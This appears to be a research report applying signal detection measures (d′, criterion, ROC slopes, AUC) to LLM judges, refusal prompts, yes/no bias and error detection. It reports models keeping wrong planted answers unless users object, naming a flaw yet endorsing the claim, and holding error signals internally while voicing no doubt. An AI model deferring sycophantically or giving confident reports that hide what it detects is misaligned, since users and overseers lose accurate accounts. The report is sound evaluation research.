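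The system prompts came in eight types, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests, asking about unclear ones, or answering only when the evidence is sufficient. Each type had three versions that differed in clarity. The vague version only named the priority ("Avoid helping with unsafe requests"), the explicit version specified when it applied, and the fullest version also covered what to do in doubtful cases.

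Gupta and Tanwisuth count refusal as the positive response. In this report's terms, safe requests are the correct items and any reply other than a refusal is an endorsement, so c has the opposite sign from theirs.

The criterion rose in all 13 models, from an average of −0.55 under the prompts that put answering first to −0.30 under those that put refusing first. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, about the average, this shift would raise the share of unsafe requests it refuses from 74% to 82% and the share of safe requests it refuses from 4% to 7%.

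Clearer prompts made the models stricter too. The average c rose from −0.51 with vague prompts to −0.36 with the fullest ones. The average d′ went from 2.36 to 2.41, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The type of prompt did affect d′, which averaged 2.46 under answer-first prompts and 2.25 under evidence-first prompts. Gupta and Tanwisuth conclude that prompts affect the criterion (c) more than discrimination (d′). They rely partly on partial eta squared, which compares the variation due to one factor with that variation plus the unexplained remainder. For the type of prompt, it was 0.29 for c and 0.08 for d′. But the differences between the two prompt types were close in size, 0.25 for c and 0.21 for d′. The same responses give an estimate of c that is about twice as precise as that of d′, so a shift of a given size stands out more in c. Better support for their conclusion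 is that c shifted in the same direction in every model, while the differences in d′ varied in direction.

The study can't show how ambiguous requests affect either measure, because it varied the clarity of the instructions and not the ambiguity of the requests. Unclear requests may still have affected the results, since about a third of all replies asked the user to clarify and the analysis counts those as non-refusals. Clarify-first prompts raised that share from 32% to 47%. If some of these clarifying questions replaced refusals of unsafe requests, d′ would fall even though the model had noticed the problem.

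The labels are also imperfect. A small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, sorted the replies without seeing the requests. One human rater agreed with the final labels on 72 of 105 replies. The rater classified 27 of the 105 as safe help, meaning a limited answer or a harmless alternative, and only 5 of those 27 had the same final label.

Cai and colleagues tested whether instructions could counter the effect of explanations. Telling judges to accept answers conservatively raised their rejection of wrong answers by 25%, compared with persuasive text alone. Telling them to work out their own answer first raised it by 13%. Under these instructions, acceptance of correct answers was 11% to 12% higher than with no explanation at all. Because the baselines differ, these results don't show whether the instructions improved discrimination or mostly reversed the change in how readily judges accepted answers.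 The effect also depended on the judge. The conservative instruction raised rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 points for Gemma 3-12B but lowered it by 1 point for InternVL3.5-8B.

### Do models lean towards yes?

People answering surveys tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, a tendency called acquiescence. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five language models for the same tendency with questions about legal texts. A neutral version of each question named both options, such as whether a contract clause was valid or void. Another version turned the first option into a yes/no question, such as "Is this clause valid?"

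In English, the yes/no version made all five models less likely to give the answer that matched the first option. GPT-4o chose that option for 63% of the neutral questions but said yes to 37% of the reworded ones. Asking "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" had a similar effect. The German and Polish results showed no consistent pattern.

Braun also asked "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", where "no" means that the clause is valid and so corresponds to the first option in the neutral version. All five models said "no" less often than they had chosen that option. GPT-4o, for example, had chosen it 2,129 times but said "no" 1,476 times. These counts fit a tendency to reject the stated claim better than a tendency to say "no". Braun concludes that the models favour the word "no" whatever it means, but he compared the "no" answers with choices of the second option, which four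 of the five models had made less often. The models may also have misread the double negative. The test used one wording per version, and all the texts came from the legal domain.

A larger comparison found no shared direction. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) asked 29 models whether conclusions followed from premises containing words such as "probably", "might" and "must". For example, if someone is probably going to a party, it follows that they might be there but not that they certainly will be. Hasan and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever a model allowed it.

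Each model's lean is its accuracy when the right answer was yes minus its accuracy when the right answer was no. Leans ranged from −0.66 to +0.84, with 15 models leaning towards yes and 14 towards no. The direction varied even within a family. Qwen3 leaned towards yes at 0.6 billion parameters (+0.84), towards no at 4 billion (−0.57) and towards yes again at 8 billion (+0.28). The 4-billion version had to answer in a fixed yes/no format, which may have affected its result.

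The next table gives d′ and c for the questions without a negation, calculated from Hasan and colleagues' published accuracies for valid and invalid conclusions. The last column gives their main measure, the "competence floor", which is the lower of a model's two accuracies. This column also covers negated questions.

| Model | H | F | d′ | c | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.997 | 0.970 | 0.87 | −2.31 | 0.10 |
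| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.994 | 0.352 | 2.89 | −1.07 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.913 | 0.288 | 1.92 | −0.40 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.892 | 0.130 | 2.36 | −0.06 | 0.57 |
| Granite 3.2 8B | 0.406 | 0.091 | 1.10 | +0.79 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.450 | 0.007 | 2.33 | +1.29 | 0.23 |

Hasan and colleagues interpret a low floor as a sign that a model answers from a fixed bias instead of the logic. That is nearly true of Qwen3 0.6B. Gemma 4 E2B also falls well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, but it endorsed 45% of valid conclusions and under 1% of invalid ones. Its d′ on these questions is higher than that of Gemma 3 27B, which passes the floor. Like accuracy, the floor combines the criterion with discrimination, so it penalizes a model that discriminates well but has a strict criterion. The valid and invalid conclusions also involve different kinds of inference, so d′ partly reflects which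 kinds the benchmark includes.

Wording could reverse a model's usual answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 said yes to 24% of questions that began "Is it incorrect that" or "Is it invalid to conclude that", and to 85% of the same questions with "not correct" or "not valid". The two wordings are logically equivalent, but in conversation "Is it not correct that...?" often invites agreement. Sonnet may have said yes to agree with the conclusion rather than to call it wrong. If so, its 61-point loss of accuracy would come from answering a different question and would not show that it could no longer tell valid conclusions from invalid ones.

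### Has ability really stayed the same?

Cai and colleagues report no *clear* change in average discrimination, which does not establish that only the threshold for endorsing changed. An interval that includes zero is compatible with no change, but also with the other values inside it.

Without explanations, the judges' average d′ was only about 0.61. Across the three kinds of supporting text, the intervals for the change in d′ run from −0.16 to +0.31, so the data are consistent with anything from losing about a quarter of the original discrimination to increasing it by about half.

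Showing that two values are practically equal requires the whole interval for their difference to lie within a chosen limit, as in Zhang and colleagues' study of validation-seeking users. With their limit of 0.2, the interval for the persuasive text is right at the limit, and the intervals for the other two kinds extend past it, to 0.26 and 0.31. All three lower ends are above −0.2, so Cai and colleagues' data give fairly good evidence that explanations did not greatly weaken the judges' average discrimination, but they do not rule out a worthwhile improvement.

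More questions would narrow the intervals. If the estimated changes stayed the same, increasing the test from 180 questions to about 310 would bring the result for plain justifications within 0.2. Step-by-step reasoning would need about 630 questions.

Gupta and Tanwisuth's result for prompt clarity comes closer to showing equality, although they present it as a non-significant difference. Their published averages and test statistic imply a standard error of about 0.03 for the 0.05 difference in d′ between the vaguest and fullest prompts. The 95% interval would be roughly −0.01 to +0.11, well within 0.2. This calculation accounts for variation between models and prompt types but not for the choice of requests, so a different set of requests could give a somewhat different result.

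An average near zero can also hide changes in individual models that cancel out. In Cai and colleagues' study, d′ rose for seven or eight of the 14 judges, depending on the kind of text, and fell for the rest. The changes ranged from −0.29 to +0.66. With so few questions, the change for one judge has a standard error of up to about 0.3, so chance alone could produce most of this spread. Gemma's rise of 0.66 is the largest of 42 changes (14 judges and three kinds of text), so it is probably partly due to chance. The study leaves open whether some judges became more discerning and others less so. Its intervals come from resampling the questions with the same 14 judges each time, so they don't account for how results might differ with other judges.

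Opposite effects can also cancel within a single judge. Explanations might point a judge to a detail it had missed in one image and distract it from the evidence in another. Its d′ could then stay the same even though the explanations changed what it noticed.

The fall in c could also occur without the bar moving. If a supporting explanation makes every answer, correct or wrong, look more plausible by the same amount, both humps move up the evidence scale together. H and F then rise exactly as they would if the humps had stayed still and the bar had moved down, so c falls and d′ does not change. No analysis of H and F can distinguish these two accounts. The results with mismatched text suggest that the judges may have treated explanations as evidence, since reasoning that did not fit the answer made them reject it. If so, removing the explanation would address the cause, while an instruction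 to be stricter would only compensate for it.

Separating c from d′ this way relies on the equal-variance model, which assumes that both humps are equally wide. If one is wider, moving the bar changes the calculated d′ even when the humps stay where they are. For example, if one hump were 25% wider, moving the bar enough to change c by 0.39, as plain justifications did, would by itself change the calculated d′ by about 0.09, up or down depending on which hump was wider. That is as large as any average change in d′ that Cai and colleagues found with supporting text.

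## What if the equal-variance model behind d-prime is wrong?

When the evidence varies more for one class of items than for the other, d′ depends on the model's threshold for endorsing an item. The resulting error in d′ tends to be largest for models that endorse nearly everything or nearly nothing.

A single operating point isn't enough to test whether the variances are equal. The equal-variance model has two unknowns, d′ and c, and a yes/no test gives two numbers, H and F, so some values of d′ and c always fit exactly. An unequal-variance model adds a third unknown, the ratio of the two widths, so infinitely many combinations of values fit the same H and F. Adding test items doesn't solve this and can make a false result more likely. Levi and colleagues describe earlier simulations in which two conditions differed only in their bars. As the simulated experiments grew larger, the share that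 found a false difference in discrimination rose to 100%, so repeating a large experiment would produce the same false result.

Unequal widths are common in people. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* reports that when observers say whether a target is present, the evidence often varies more on trials with a target than on trials without one. In recognition memory, the distribution for studied items is typically about 25% wider than the one for new items.

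### The same ability with five different bars

Suppose a model's evidence for flawed items has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and its evidence for correct items has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.67. If the bar is at k, then:

- z(F) = −k
- z(H) = (1 − k)/1.67
- d′ = z(H) − z(F) = 0.60 + 0.40k

The equal-variance formulas give the following results as the bar rises.

| Bar | H | F | d′ | c |
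|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| −0.75 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.3 | −0.9 |
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.9 | +0.3 |
| 1.5 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 1.2 | +0.9 |

With a bar of 1.5, the model looks like a moderately good checker. With a bar of −1.5, it endorses 93% of both classes and seems to approve items regardless of whether they are correct. But the area under its ROC curve (AUC) is 0.70 at both bars, so a randomly chosen correct item has more evidence in its favour than a randomly chosen flawed one 70% of the time. A model can therefore endorse nearly everything and have a d′ of zero, yet still have evidence that separates good items from bad.

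At a bar of −2, d′ is −0.20, because the model endorses 96% of correct items and 98% of flawed ones. The distribution of correct items is so wide that a few of them look worse than almost any flawed item. A very lenient model rejects only the items that look worst, and most of those are correct.

The size of the error follows from s, the standard deviation for flawed items divided by the standard deviation for correct items. When only the bar moves:

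change in d′ = [2(1 − s)/(1 + s)] × change in c

Here s is 0.60, so d′ rises by 0.5 for each unit increase in c. At c = 0, d′ would be 0.75.

If the flawed items have the wider distribution, d′ errs in the other direction and overrates lenient models. In the Reddit verdicts that Cheng and colleagues collected, GPT-4o's d′ was 0.60 higher than Gemini 1.5 Flash's, but its c was 1.27 lower. If the distribution of evidence for at-fault posters were 1.67 times as wide as the one for blameless posters, the difference in c alone would produce a gap of about 0.64 in d′, slightly more than the gap observed. GPT-4o's lead might then come entirely from its lower criterion. The two published rates can't rule this out.

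### Getting more than one operating point

An ROC curve plots H against F for every position of the bar. To trace one, the tester needs several operating points that differ only in the bar's position. The tester can get these points in three common ways.

In the confidence-rating method, the model rates each item from 1 (certainly flawed) to 6 (certainly correct). The analyst first counts only 6s as endorsements, then 5s and 6s, and so on, which gives five pairs of H and F. Suppose 38 of 100 correct items and 7 of 100 flawed ones get a 6, while 18 correct and 16 flawed ones get a 5. The first pair is H = 0.38 and F = 0.07, and the next is H = 0.56 and F = 0.23. These are the last two rows of the table, in reverse order. The method needs a model that uses the whole scale. If nearly every rating is a 6, most of the points will lie close together.

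The analyst can use token probabilities to score each item as the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". This score is continuous, so it can distinguish items that get the same yes/no answer, and the analyst can set the threshold anywhere afterwards without querying the model again. Laubrock added up the probabilities of different spellings of each answer, averaged the score over both orders of the options, and excluded from statistical comparisons any condition in which the two answers together had less than 30% of the probability.

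The tester gives the model the same items under instructions that encourage more or less caution, and each instruction supplies one point. This works only if the instruction moves the criterion without changing the evidence. In Cacioli's study of factual questions, a cautious system prompt made two small models decline to answer 8% to 11% of the time. The prompt barely moved the criterion but lowered the measured discrimination.

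The explanations that Cai and colleagues showed to their judges give a rough curve of this kind. The average rates with mismatched text, no text and step-by-step reasoning, converted to z values, lie close to a straight line with a slope of 1.07. This is only weak support for using d′ in their study, because the points are averages over 14 judges and the added text may have changed the evidence as well as the judges' readiness to endorse.

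### The slope, d_a and the area

Once the analyst converts H and F to z values, normal distributions predict a straight line:

z(H) = intercept + s × z(F)

The slope s is the same ratio of standard deviations as before. It is 1 when the two distributions are equally wide, below 1 when the evidence for correct items is more spread out, and above 1 when the evidence for flawed items is more spread out. In the example, both the slope and the intercept are 0.60. If a study counts rejections as the positive response, its slope is 1/s, so a reader has to know which response the study counted before interpreting the slope.

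An equivalent check is to calculate d′ separately at each confidence level. *Dissociating sensitivity from bias in the Mini Profile of Music Perception Skills* did this for individual listeners who judged whether pieces of music were the same. For one example listener, d′ was similar at every level, as the equal-variance model requires, but for another it clearly differed between levels.

When the slope isn't 1, a better measure is d_a, the distance between the two means divided by the root mean square of the two standard deviations:

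d_a = √[2/(1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

The expression in the second pair of brackets is the line's intercept, so d_a has the same value at every point on the line. In the example, d_a is 1.21 × 0.60 = 0.73 for all five bars. If s = 1, d_a equals d′. The two are also close at c = 0, even when the widths are quite different; in the example, d′ is 0.75 there. This makes d′ usable for a model whose criterion is near zero, even if the equal-variance assumption is wrong.

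For normal distributions, d_a is also another way of writing the AUC:

AUC = Φ(d_a/√2), or equivalently d_a = √2 × z(AUC)

A d_a of 0.73 corresponds to an AUC of Φ(0.51), or 0.70. Laubrock uses the same relationship to calculate d′ from the AUC, so his d′ does not depend on the decision threshold or on equal variances.

Levi and colleagues recommend d_a after simulating 1,962 combinations of distributions, bars and sample sizes, with 10,000 experiments for each. Their procedure requires at least three operating points per person in each condition. It estimates the slope in each condition, averages the two, and calculates d_a from that average and the H and F at the middle of the rating scale. When the simulated evidence was normal, d_a produced false differences in about 5% of experiments, the rate expected of a sound test, whether or not the widths were equal.

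Assuming a typical slope from earlier research is risky. In memory experiments the average slope is about 0.8, but some people's slopes are as low as 0.5 and others' are above 1. Levi and colleagues found that a fixed value of 0.8 worked only in a few scenarios where the true slope was exactly 0.8. This is a reason to estimate the slope separately for each language model and each set of items.

### A′ and other ways round the assumption

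A′ looks like a simpler solution because it needs only H and F and doesn't use z. When H is at least as large as F:

A′ = ½ + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / [4H(1 − F)]

A′ was presented as free of assumptions about the distributions, but later work showed that it implicitly assumes either rectangular distributions or logistic ones (which look much like normal ones), depending on how good the discrimination is. In the worked example, A′ rises from 0.50 with the lowest bar to 0.69 with the middle one and 0.79 with the highest, while the true area stays at 0.70.

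Any formula that measures discrimination from a single pair of H and F assumes a shape for the ROC curve. It gives many different pairs the same score, which treats them as equally good discrimination, and those pairs form the assumed curve. For H − F, the assumed curves are straight lines with a slope of 1. If the model's real curve has another shape, a change in its readiness to endorse will look like a change in its ability to notice errors.

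The ratio H/F has the same weakness. Rotello and Chen (2016), in *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions*, criticize using it to choose between police identification procedures, because it also depends on how willing witnesses are to pick someone. In the worked example, the ratio rises from 1.0 to 5.7 as the bar moves from −1.5 to 1.5. It still describes how much one endorsement should change a user's mind, but it shouldn't be used to rank models by ability. Rotello and Chen recommend the AUC, or the area under part of the ROC curve when high false-alarm rates can't occur.

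The AUC needs no assumption about the distributions if the analyst has the whole curve. With only a few points, the usual method joins them with straight lines, and the area depends on where the points are. In the example, the area is 0.60 using the points for the three lowest bars and 0.70 using the three highest. Levi and colleagues found that with this version of the AUC, a change in bar often looked like a change in discrimination. Token probabilities largely avoid the problem because they supply almost as many points as there are items.

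The evidence may also not be normally distributed. In a threshold model, an observer either detects what an item is or guesses. Suppose a language model notices the error in 40% of flawed items and rejects them, but endorses everything else at some fixed rate. If that rate is 95%, d′ is 1.47 (H = 0.95, F = 0.57), but if it is 50%, d′ is 0.52 (H = 0.50, F = 0.30), even though the model notices just as many errors. Using d_a would not fix this, because it also assumes normal distributions. A clearly curved line after the conversion to z values is a warning that the evidence may not be normal.

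### Slopes measured in language models

Cacioli tested three small models released in 2024: Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Llama-3-8B-Base, which has had no instruction tuning. Each model answered 8,000 factual questions at each of seven temperatures, for a total of 168,000 trials. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is.

In this test, unlike an endorsement test, the models never accepted or rejected anything. Cacioli compared correct and incorrect answers that the models had written themselves, using the average log-probability of an answer's tokens as the evidence. A follow-up, *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026), acknowledges as a limitation that this kind of test has no signal-absent trials and no yes/no response.

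The slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, temperature and question set, and mostly between 0.5 and 0.85. The evidence therefore varied more for correct answers than for incorrect ones. Cacioli's explanation is that a model's knowledge is strong for some correct answers and barely sufficient for others, while its errors tend to get middling probabilities. The table shows results for the larger question set.

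| Model | Slope at temperature 1 | AUC, temperature 0.1 → 2 | c, temperature 0.1 → 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.63 | 0.74 → 0.81 | −2.85 → −2.07 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 0.57 | 0.62 → 0.76 | −2.88 → −2.56 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 0.78 | 0.75 → 0.86 | −2.51 → −1.43 |

Cacioli had predicted that raising the temperature would move the criterion without changing the AUC, like changing the rewards in an experiment with people, but both changed. One reason is that a higher temperature changes which answers the model writes, so the items are no longer the same. The base model's AUC rose because the probabilities of its right and wrong answers became better separated. The models didn't become more knowledgeable, and the base model's accuracy fell from 59% to 34%. Changing the temperature is therefore a poor way to trace an ROC curve in this kind of test.

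The slopes are good evidence against assuming equal widths, but the unequal-variance normal model doesn't fit these data well either. Cacioli also estimated the ratio of widths directly, which should reproduce the slope, and got 0.88 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 0.57 for Mistral and 1.17 for the base model. The paper's definition of s is inconsistent with its formula for d_a, so it is unclear which standard deviation is the numerator in this ratio. Neither reading makes the estimates match the slopes of all three models.

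At temperature 1, Mistral had the highest d_a of the three models, 1.97, and Cacioli calls it a more capable discriminator than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose d_a was 1.39. But Mistral also had the lowest AUC, 0.71, which would correspond to a d_a of only about 0.8 if the distributions were normal. Cacioli warns that Mistral's d_a is unreliable because many of the probability bins used to estimate it were nearly empty. The AUC is therefore the safer guide to how well Mistral discriminates.

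These slopes may not apply to endorsement. An answer's probability depends partly on how natural its wording is, and a model judging someone else's work might have quite different distributions. The models tested are also much smaller and older than those now used to check code and grade answers.

### Can the criterion move by itself?

Even if the widths are unequal, signal detection theory could still be right that a change in a model's readiness to say yes moves it along its ROC curve without changing the curve. Two studies tested this.

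Laubrock varied the order of the answer options and the stated share of AI-written texts in his authorship test. He tested six base models and their post-trained versions (trained further as assistants) on three sets of German texts. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the criterion, c, towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the answers were too uniform for c to move much. Across all 72, c changed by an average of 1.19, while d′ changed by an average of 0.14 with no consistent direction. Reversing the options changed c by 0.78 and d′ by 0.16.

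The separation was good but not perfect, because the 95% interval for the change in d′ excluded zero in 28 of the 72 comparisons. The fairest test is probably the 14 comparisons in which neither condition produced nearly uniform answers. In those, c changed reliably in all 14 and d′ in only three.

Laubrock also used token probabilities to check whether every text shifted by the same amount, as it should if only the criterion moves. In the base models, the shift in log-odds was nearly uniform. In the post-trained models, it varied considerably from text to text, with a standard deviation as high as 3.14. For those models, the stated share seems to have changed the evidence for some texts more than for others. Laubrock's d′ comes from the AUC, so the fact that it stayed nearly constant supports the separation of discrimination from the criterion but doesn't show whether the two distributions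 are equally wide.

Dong and colleagues took a different approach, in which a rule calculates how strong the evidence for "yes" is. Each question describes a physical situation and a tool and asks whether using the tool would be wise. The evidence score is the number of steps by which the tool brings the situation closer to normal. A humidifier that adds two steps of moisture scores +2 in a room that is two steps too dry and −2 in one that is three steps too wet. For each of 44 open models, they fitted a curve to the yes-rate at each score x:

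probability of yes = 1/(1 + e^(−a(x − τ)))

The slope a measures discrimination, and the crossing point τ, where the curve reaches 50%, measures the criterion. A positive τ means the model outputs "yes" less often than the rule warrants.

The models responded to the direction of the evidence but hardly at all to its size. Among the 21 models whose crossing point was well determined, the median yes-rate for harmful actions was 13% to 17%, whether they made things one step worse or three. For helpful actions it was 43% to 52%, with no clear rise as the benefit grew. For actions that overshot slightly and left things no better, it was 40%. A step function predicted the answers about as well as the smooth curve. In 9 of the 21 models, the yes-rate never reached 50%, so their τ is an extrapolation.

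The crossing point, τ, also depends on d′ as well as c. Dong and colleagues found that τ was almost exactly −0.09 + 3.22 × c/d′. Two models with a c of +0.5 would therefore have crossing points of about 1.5 and 0.7 if their d′ values were 1 and 2. If τ moves towards zero, the model may have become less cautious, or its discrimination may simply have improved.

Their more convincing test changed the criterion deliberately. They nudged a model's internal activations towards "yes", then trained an unmodified copy to imitate the nudged model. They did this with four models and tested the copies on six other benchmarks. In all 23 model–benchmark pairs that they scored, c moved towards acting. On the five benchmarks where they could calculate an AUC from answer probabilities, it stayed within 0.02 of its original value. Since the AUC doesn't assume equal widths, this is strong evidence that training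 can change a model's readiness to act with almost no change in its discrimination. Training on the correct answers instead changed both a and τ.

### What is the noise in a model that always gives the same answer?

A language model that always picks its most probable answer has almost no noise of its own, so the spread in its evidence comes from differences between items.

Random sampling often adds only a little variation between runs. When Dong and colleagues ran nine models twice at a temperature of 0.7, the two runs agreed on 93% to 100% of questions.

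If a model gives a one-word answer and L is the log-odds of "yes", sampling at temperature T produces "yes" with probability 1/(1 + e^(−L/T)). This is the same as adding random noise with a standard deviation of about 1.8T to L and endorsing the item if the total is above zero. If L has a standard deviation of 2 within each class of items, sampling at a temperature of 1 shrinks d′ to about 74% of its value without sampling. If the standard deviation is 0.5, d′ shrinks to about 27%. Both figures are within the range that Laubrock measured, with the smaller one typical of base models. The criterion shrinks towards zero by the same factor, because sampling widens the distributions without moving the threshold. Two testers could therefore report quite different values for the same model if only one of them used sampling.

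When the noise comes from the items, the items also determine the widths of the two distributions, so the tester can make the widths unequal by accident. Suppose half of the flawed items contain blatant errors, with a mean evidence of −2, and half contain subtle ones, with a mean of 0. The correct items have a mean of 1, and each of the three groups has a standard deviation of 1. The flawed items combined have a standard deviation of 1.41, so the equal-variance model no longer fits. As a result, d′ varies with the bar. It is 1.4 with the bar at 1, 1.6 at 0 and 2.0 at −1. If d′ were calculated separately for each type of error, it would be 3 for blatant errors and 1 for subtle ones at every bar.

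Noise between items also limits how much repetition helps. If the noise varied independently from trial to trial, averaging the evidence from four presentations of an item would double d′. A deterministic model gains nothing from four identical presentations. If its d′ is 1.0 and each correct item is paired with a flawed one, the evidence favors the flawed item in about 24% of pairs, and the model gets those pairs wrong every time.

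Changing the prompt can produce variation that doesn't appear when the same prompt is run repeatedly. Dong and colleagues reworded their questions in several ways, and the models' ranking by discrimination stayed nearly the same for most versions, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.94. When the answers were lettered options with "No" first, the correlation fell to 0.58.

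## Does a d-prime near zero show that the model cannot notice the error?

No, a d-prime near zero shows that the model endorsed flawed items about as often as correct ones in one test. The same model may distinguish them well under different conditions.

In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to track a small program that updates two counters in each round, and to say whether one counter would end up above or below a given value. They then replaced the model's answer with a planted one, worked out round by round, and asked for a final answer. Some planted answers were correct, while others contained a mistake in one round that led to the wrong conclusion.

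When the user made no comment, Sonnet kept the wrong answer in 99.7% of replies, about as often as it kept the right one. When the user said, "I don't think your answer is right," Sonnet dropped the wrong answer in 57% of replies and the right one in only 6%. If keeping an answer counts as endorsing it, H is 0.94 and F is 0.43, so d′ = 1.55 + 0.18 = 1.73. When the user asked, "Are you sure?", d′ was about 1.4. These values are rough because the test used only about 20 questions on one kind of program. Still, Sonnet could find many of the errors when the user questioned its answer.

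A d′ near zero has at least four possible explanations. (This assumes that the tester has ruled out a small sample and unequal widths, which can bring d′ to zero even when the evidence separates the two classes.)

| Explanation | What to check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the knowledge | Ask the underlying question without a proposed answer | Its own answers are mostly wrong |
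| It has the information but does not use it in the verdict | Examine its token probabilities or internal activations, or give it a reason to check again | The internal signal separates the items, or the verdicts improve |
| It names the flaw and endorses anyway | Compare its stated reasons with its verdicts | The reasons identify the planted flaw, but the verdict is still "correct" |
| The question format hides the difference | Present the same items in another format | The model separates them in the new format |

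Several of these can apply to one model, which may be ignorant about some items and ignore what it knows about others.

Asking the model the underlying question is the most direct check for missing knowledge, but it isn't conclusive. The judges Cai and colleagues tested sometimes endorsed wrong answers even to easy questions they could nearly always answer themselves. Checking an answer can also be easier than finding it. Someone who can't factor 8,633 can still multiply two proposed factors to check them.

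### Errors that a probe can find

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) looked for signs of errors in models' activations, the numbers that a network computes at each layer as it processes a text. They generated 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps and made 1,400 worked solutions, 900 of which contained a planted error. The errors ranged from small, such as a result off by one, to large, such as a result ten times too big. Later steps used the wrong number, as they would in a real calculation.

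Goel and colleagues tested five variants of small Qwen and Llama models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. For each layer, they trained a linear probe, a classifier that uses a weighted sum of the activations to predict whether the text contains an error. They then tested the probe on examples they had left out of training.

At the best layer, the probes had an AUC between 0.985 and 0.997, depending on the model. If the evidence is normally distributed, that corresponds to a d′ of about 3.1 to 3.9. Six other measures used the model's word probabilities to estimate its uncertainty, for example by how evenly it spread probability over possible next words. The best of these had an AUC of only 0.57 to 0.69, or a d′ of about 0.3 to 0.7.

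The models' words were even less informative. None of the four variants that answered without extended reasoning expressed doubt in any of its 258 replies. When Goel and colleagues asked for a confidence score, the models used only two values, and answers rated high were wrong about as often as answers rated low.

The models in this study were continuing a calculation, however, and nobody asked them whether the earlier step was right. A direct question might have brought out some of the information that the probes found, so we can't infer from the study what d′ the models would have had if asked to judge such steps.

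The probes also failed to predict which errors would spoil the final answer, with AUCs of 0.47 to 0.53. Goel and colleagues treat this as their central result, but the AUCs may be imprecise because an error counted as spoiling an answer only if the model had solved the clean version of the problem. None of the five variants solved more than 31% of the clean problems.

### Does the model use what the probe finds?

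A probe is a separate classifier trained on labelled examples. It can use any difference between correct and flawed texts, including differences that play no part in the model's own answers, so a successful probe doesn't prove that the model noticed the errors.

Two results strengthen this objection. First, part of the signal was already present at the embedding layer, which converts each piece of text into a list of numbers without relating the pieces to one another. A probe that used the average of these lists had an AUC of about 0.91. The numbers written in the text must therefore have carried much of the signal by themselves, perhaps because correct results tended to look different from wrong ones.

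Second, the probe's signal could change without much effect on the answers. When Goel and colleagues had a model redo the faulty step, the share of error texts that triggered the probe fell from nearly 100% to 32–39%, but accuracy did not improve correspondingly. They claim only that the activations contain the information, not that the models use it.

However, the probes did more than memorize particular errors. When Goel and colleagues left one type of error out of the probes' training, the AUC for that type stayed above 0.91 in every model. This held even for off-by-one results, which look the most like correct ones.

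A stronger test would be to change the activations that the probe reads and check whether the model's verdict changes too. Goel and colleagues leave this to future work. Without that test, a successful probe weakens the claim that the model had no information about the error, but it doesn't show whether the model could have acted on that information. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the information may be present in a form that a weighted sum can't detect.

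### Naming the flaw and endorsing the claim

Sometimes no probe is needed because the model states the problem itself. *CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models accept unjustified causal claims. In one scenario, golfers who use a certain brand of ball have better scores, but they are also more experienced and train harder. A careful reader would point this out and decline to credit the ball.

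In 1,000 cases with a known flaw, Geng and colleagues recorded whether the model identified the flaw and whether its final answer took it into account. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

| Model | Named the flaw | Named it, but the verdict ignored it | Share of named flaws that the verdict ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 77.4% | 51.1% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 47.9% | 58% |
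| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.3% | 51.0% | 62% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.2% | 49.5% | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.2% | 55.2% | 63% |

The models named most of the flaws, then disregarded more than half of the ones they had named. All five are old, though. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and the newest, Gemini 2.5 Flash, dates from 2025.

This set contained no valid claims, so it is hard to say how much the models noticed. A model that mentions a possible hidden cause in every reply would name many of the flaws without having spotted any of them. To rule this out, a tester needs to know how often the model raises the same objection to valid claims. Without valid claims, there is also no hit rate, so d′ can't be calculated.

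Other results in the same paper suggest that the rate of ignored flaws depends heavily on the cases or the scoring. Four of the five models also judged 1,360 false causal claims that a correlation made tempting. GPT-3.5 accepted 17% of them, Llama 3.3 70B 15%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.5%. It would be surprising if Claude endorsed 1.5% of false claims in one set and 55% in a similar set, so some of the verdicts that Geng and colleagues counted as ignoring the flaw may not have been endorsements.

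A smaller set of 50 valid and 50 invalid claims provides acceptance rates for both kinds. GPT-3.5 accepted 90% of the valid claims and none of the invalid ones, so it could clearly respond to at least some of the flaws. Claude 3.5 Haiku accepted 40% of the valid claims and 4% of the invalid ones, which gives a d′ of 1.50 and a c of +1.00. It accepted so few valid claims largely because its threshold for accepting any claim was strict.

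Models sometimes act on the flaws they name. Huang and Zhang examined a sample of Sonnet's replies to the wrong derivations. In 39% of them, Sonnet named the faulty round or its correct value, and in all of those it also corrected the answer.

The type of task may explain the difference. A wrong step in a calculation usually means the result is wrong, but a possible hidden cause may only weaken a causal claim. A model that mentions a possible hidden cause and still endorses the claim may have judged the flaw minor, while the answer key counts it as disqualifying. In that case, telling the model which flaws are disqualifying might help more than training it to find flaws.

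### Ignorance or deference?

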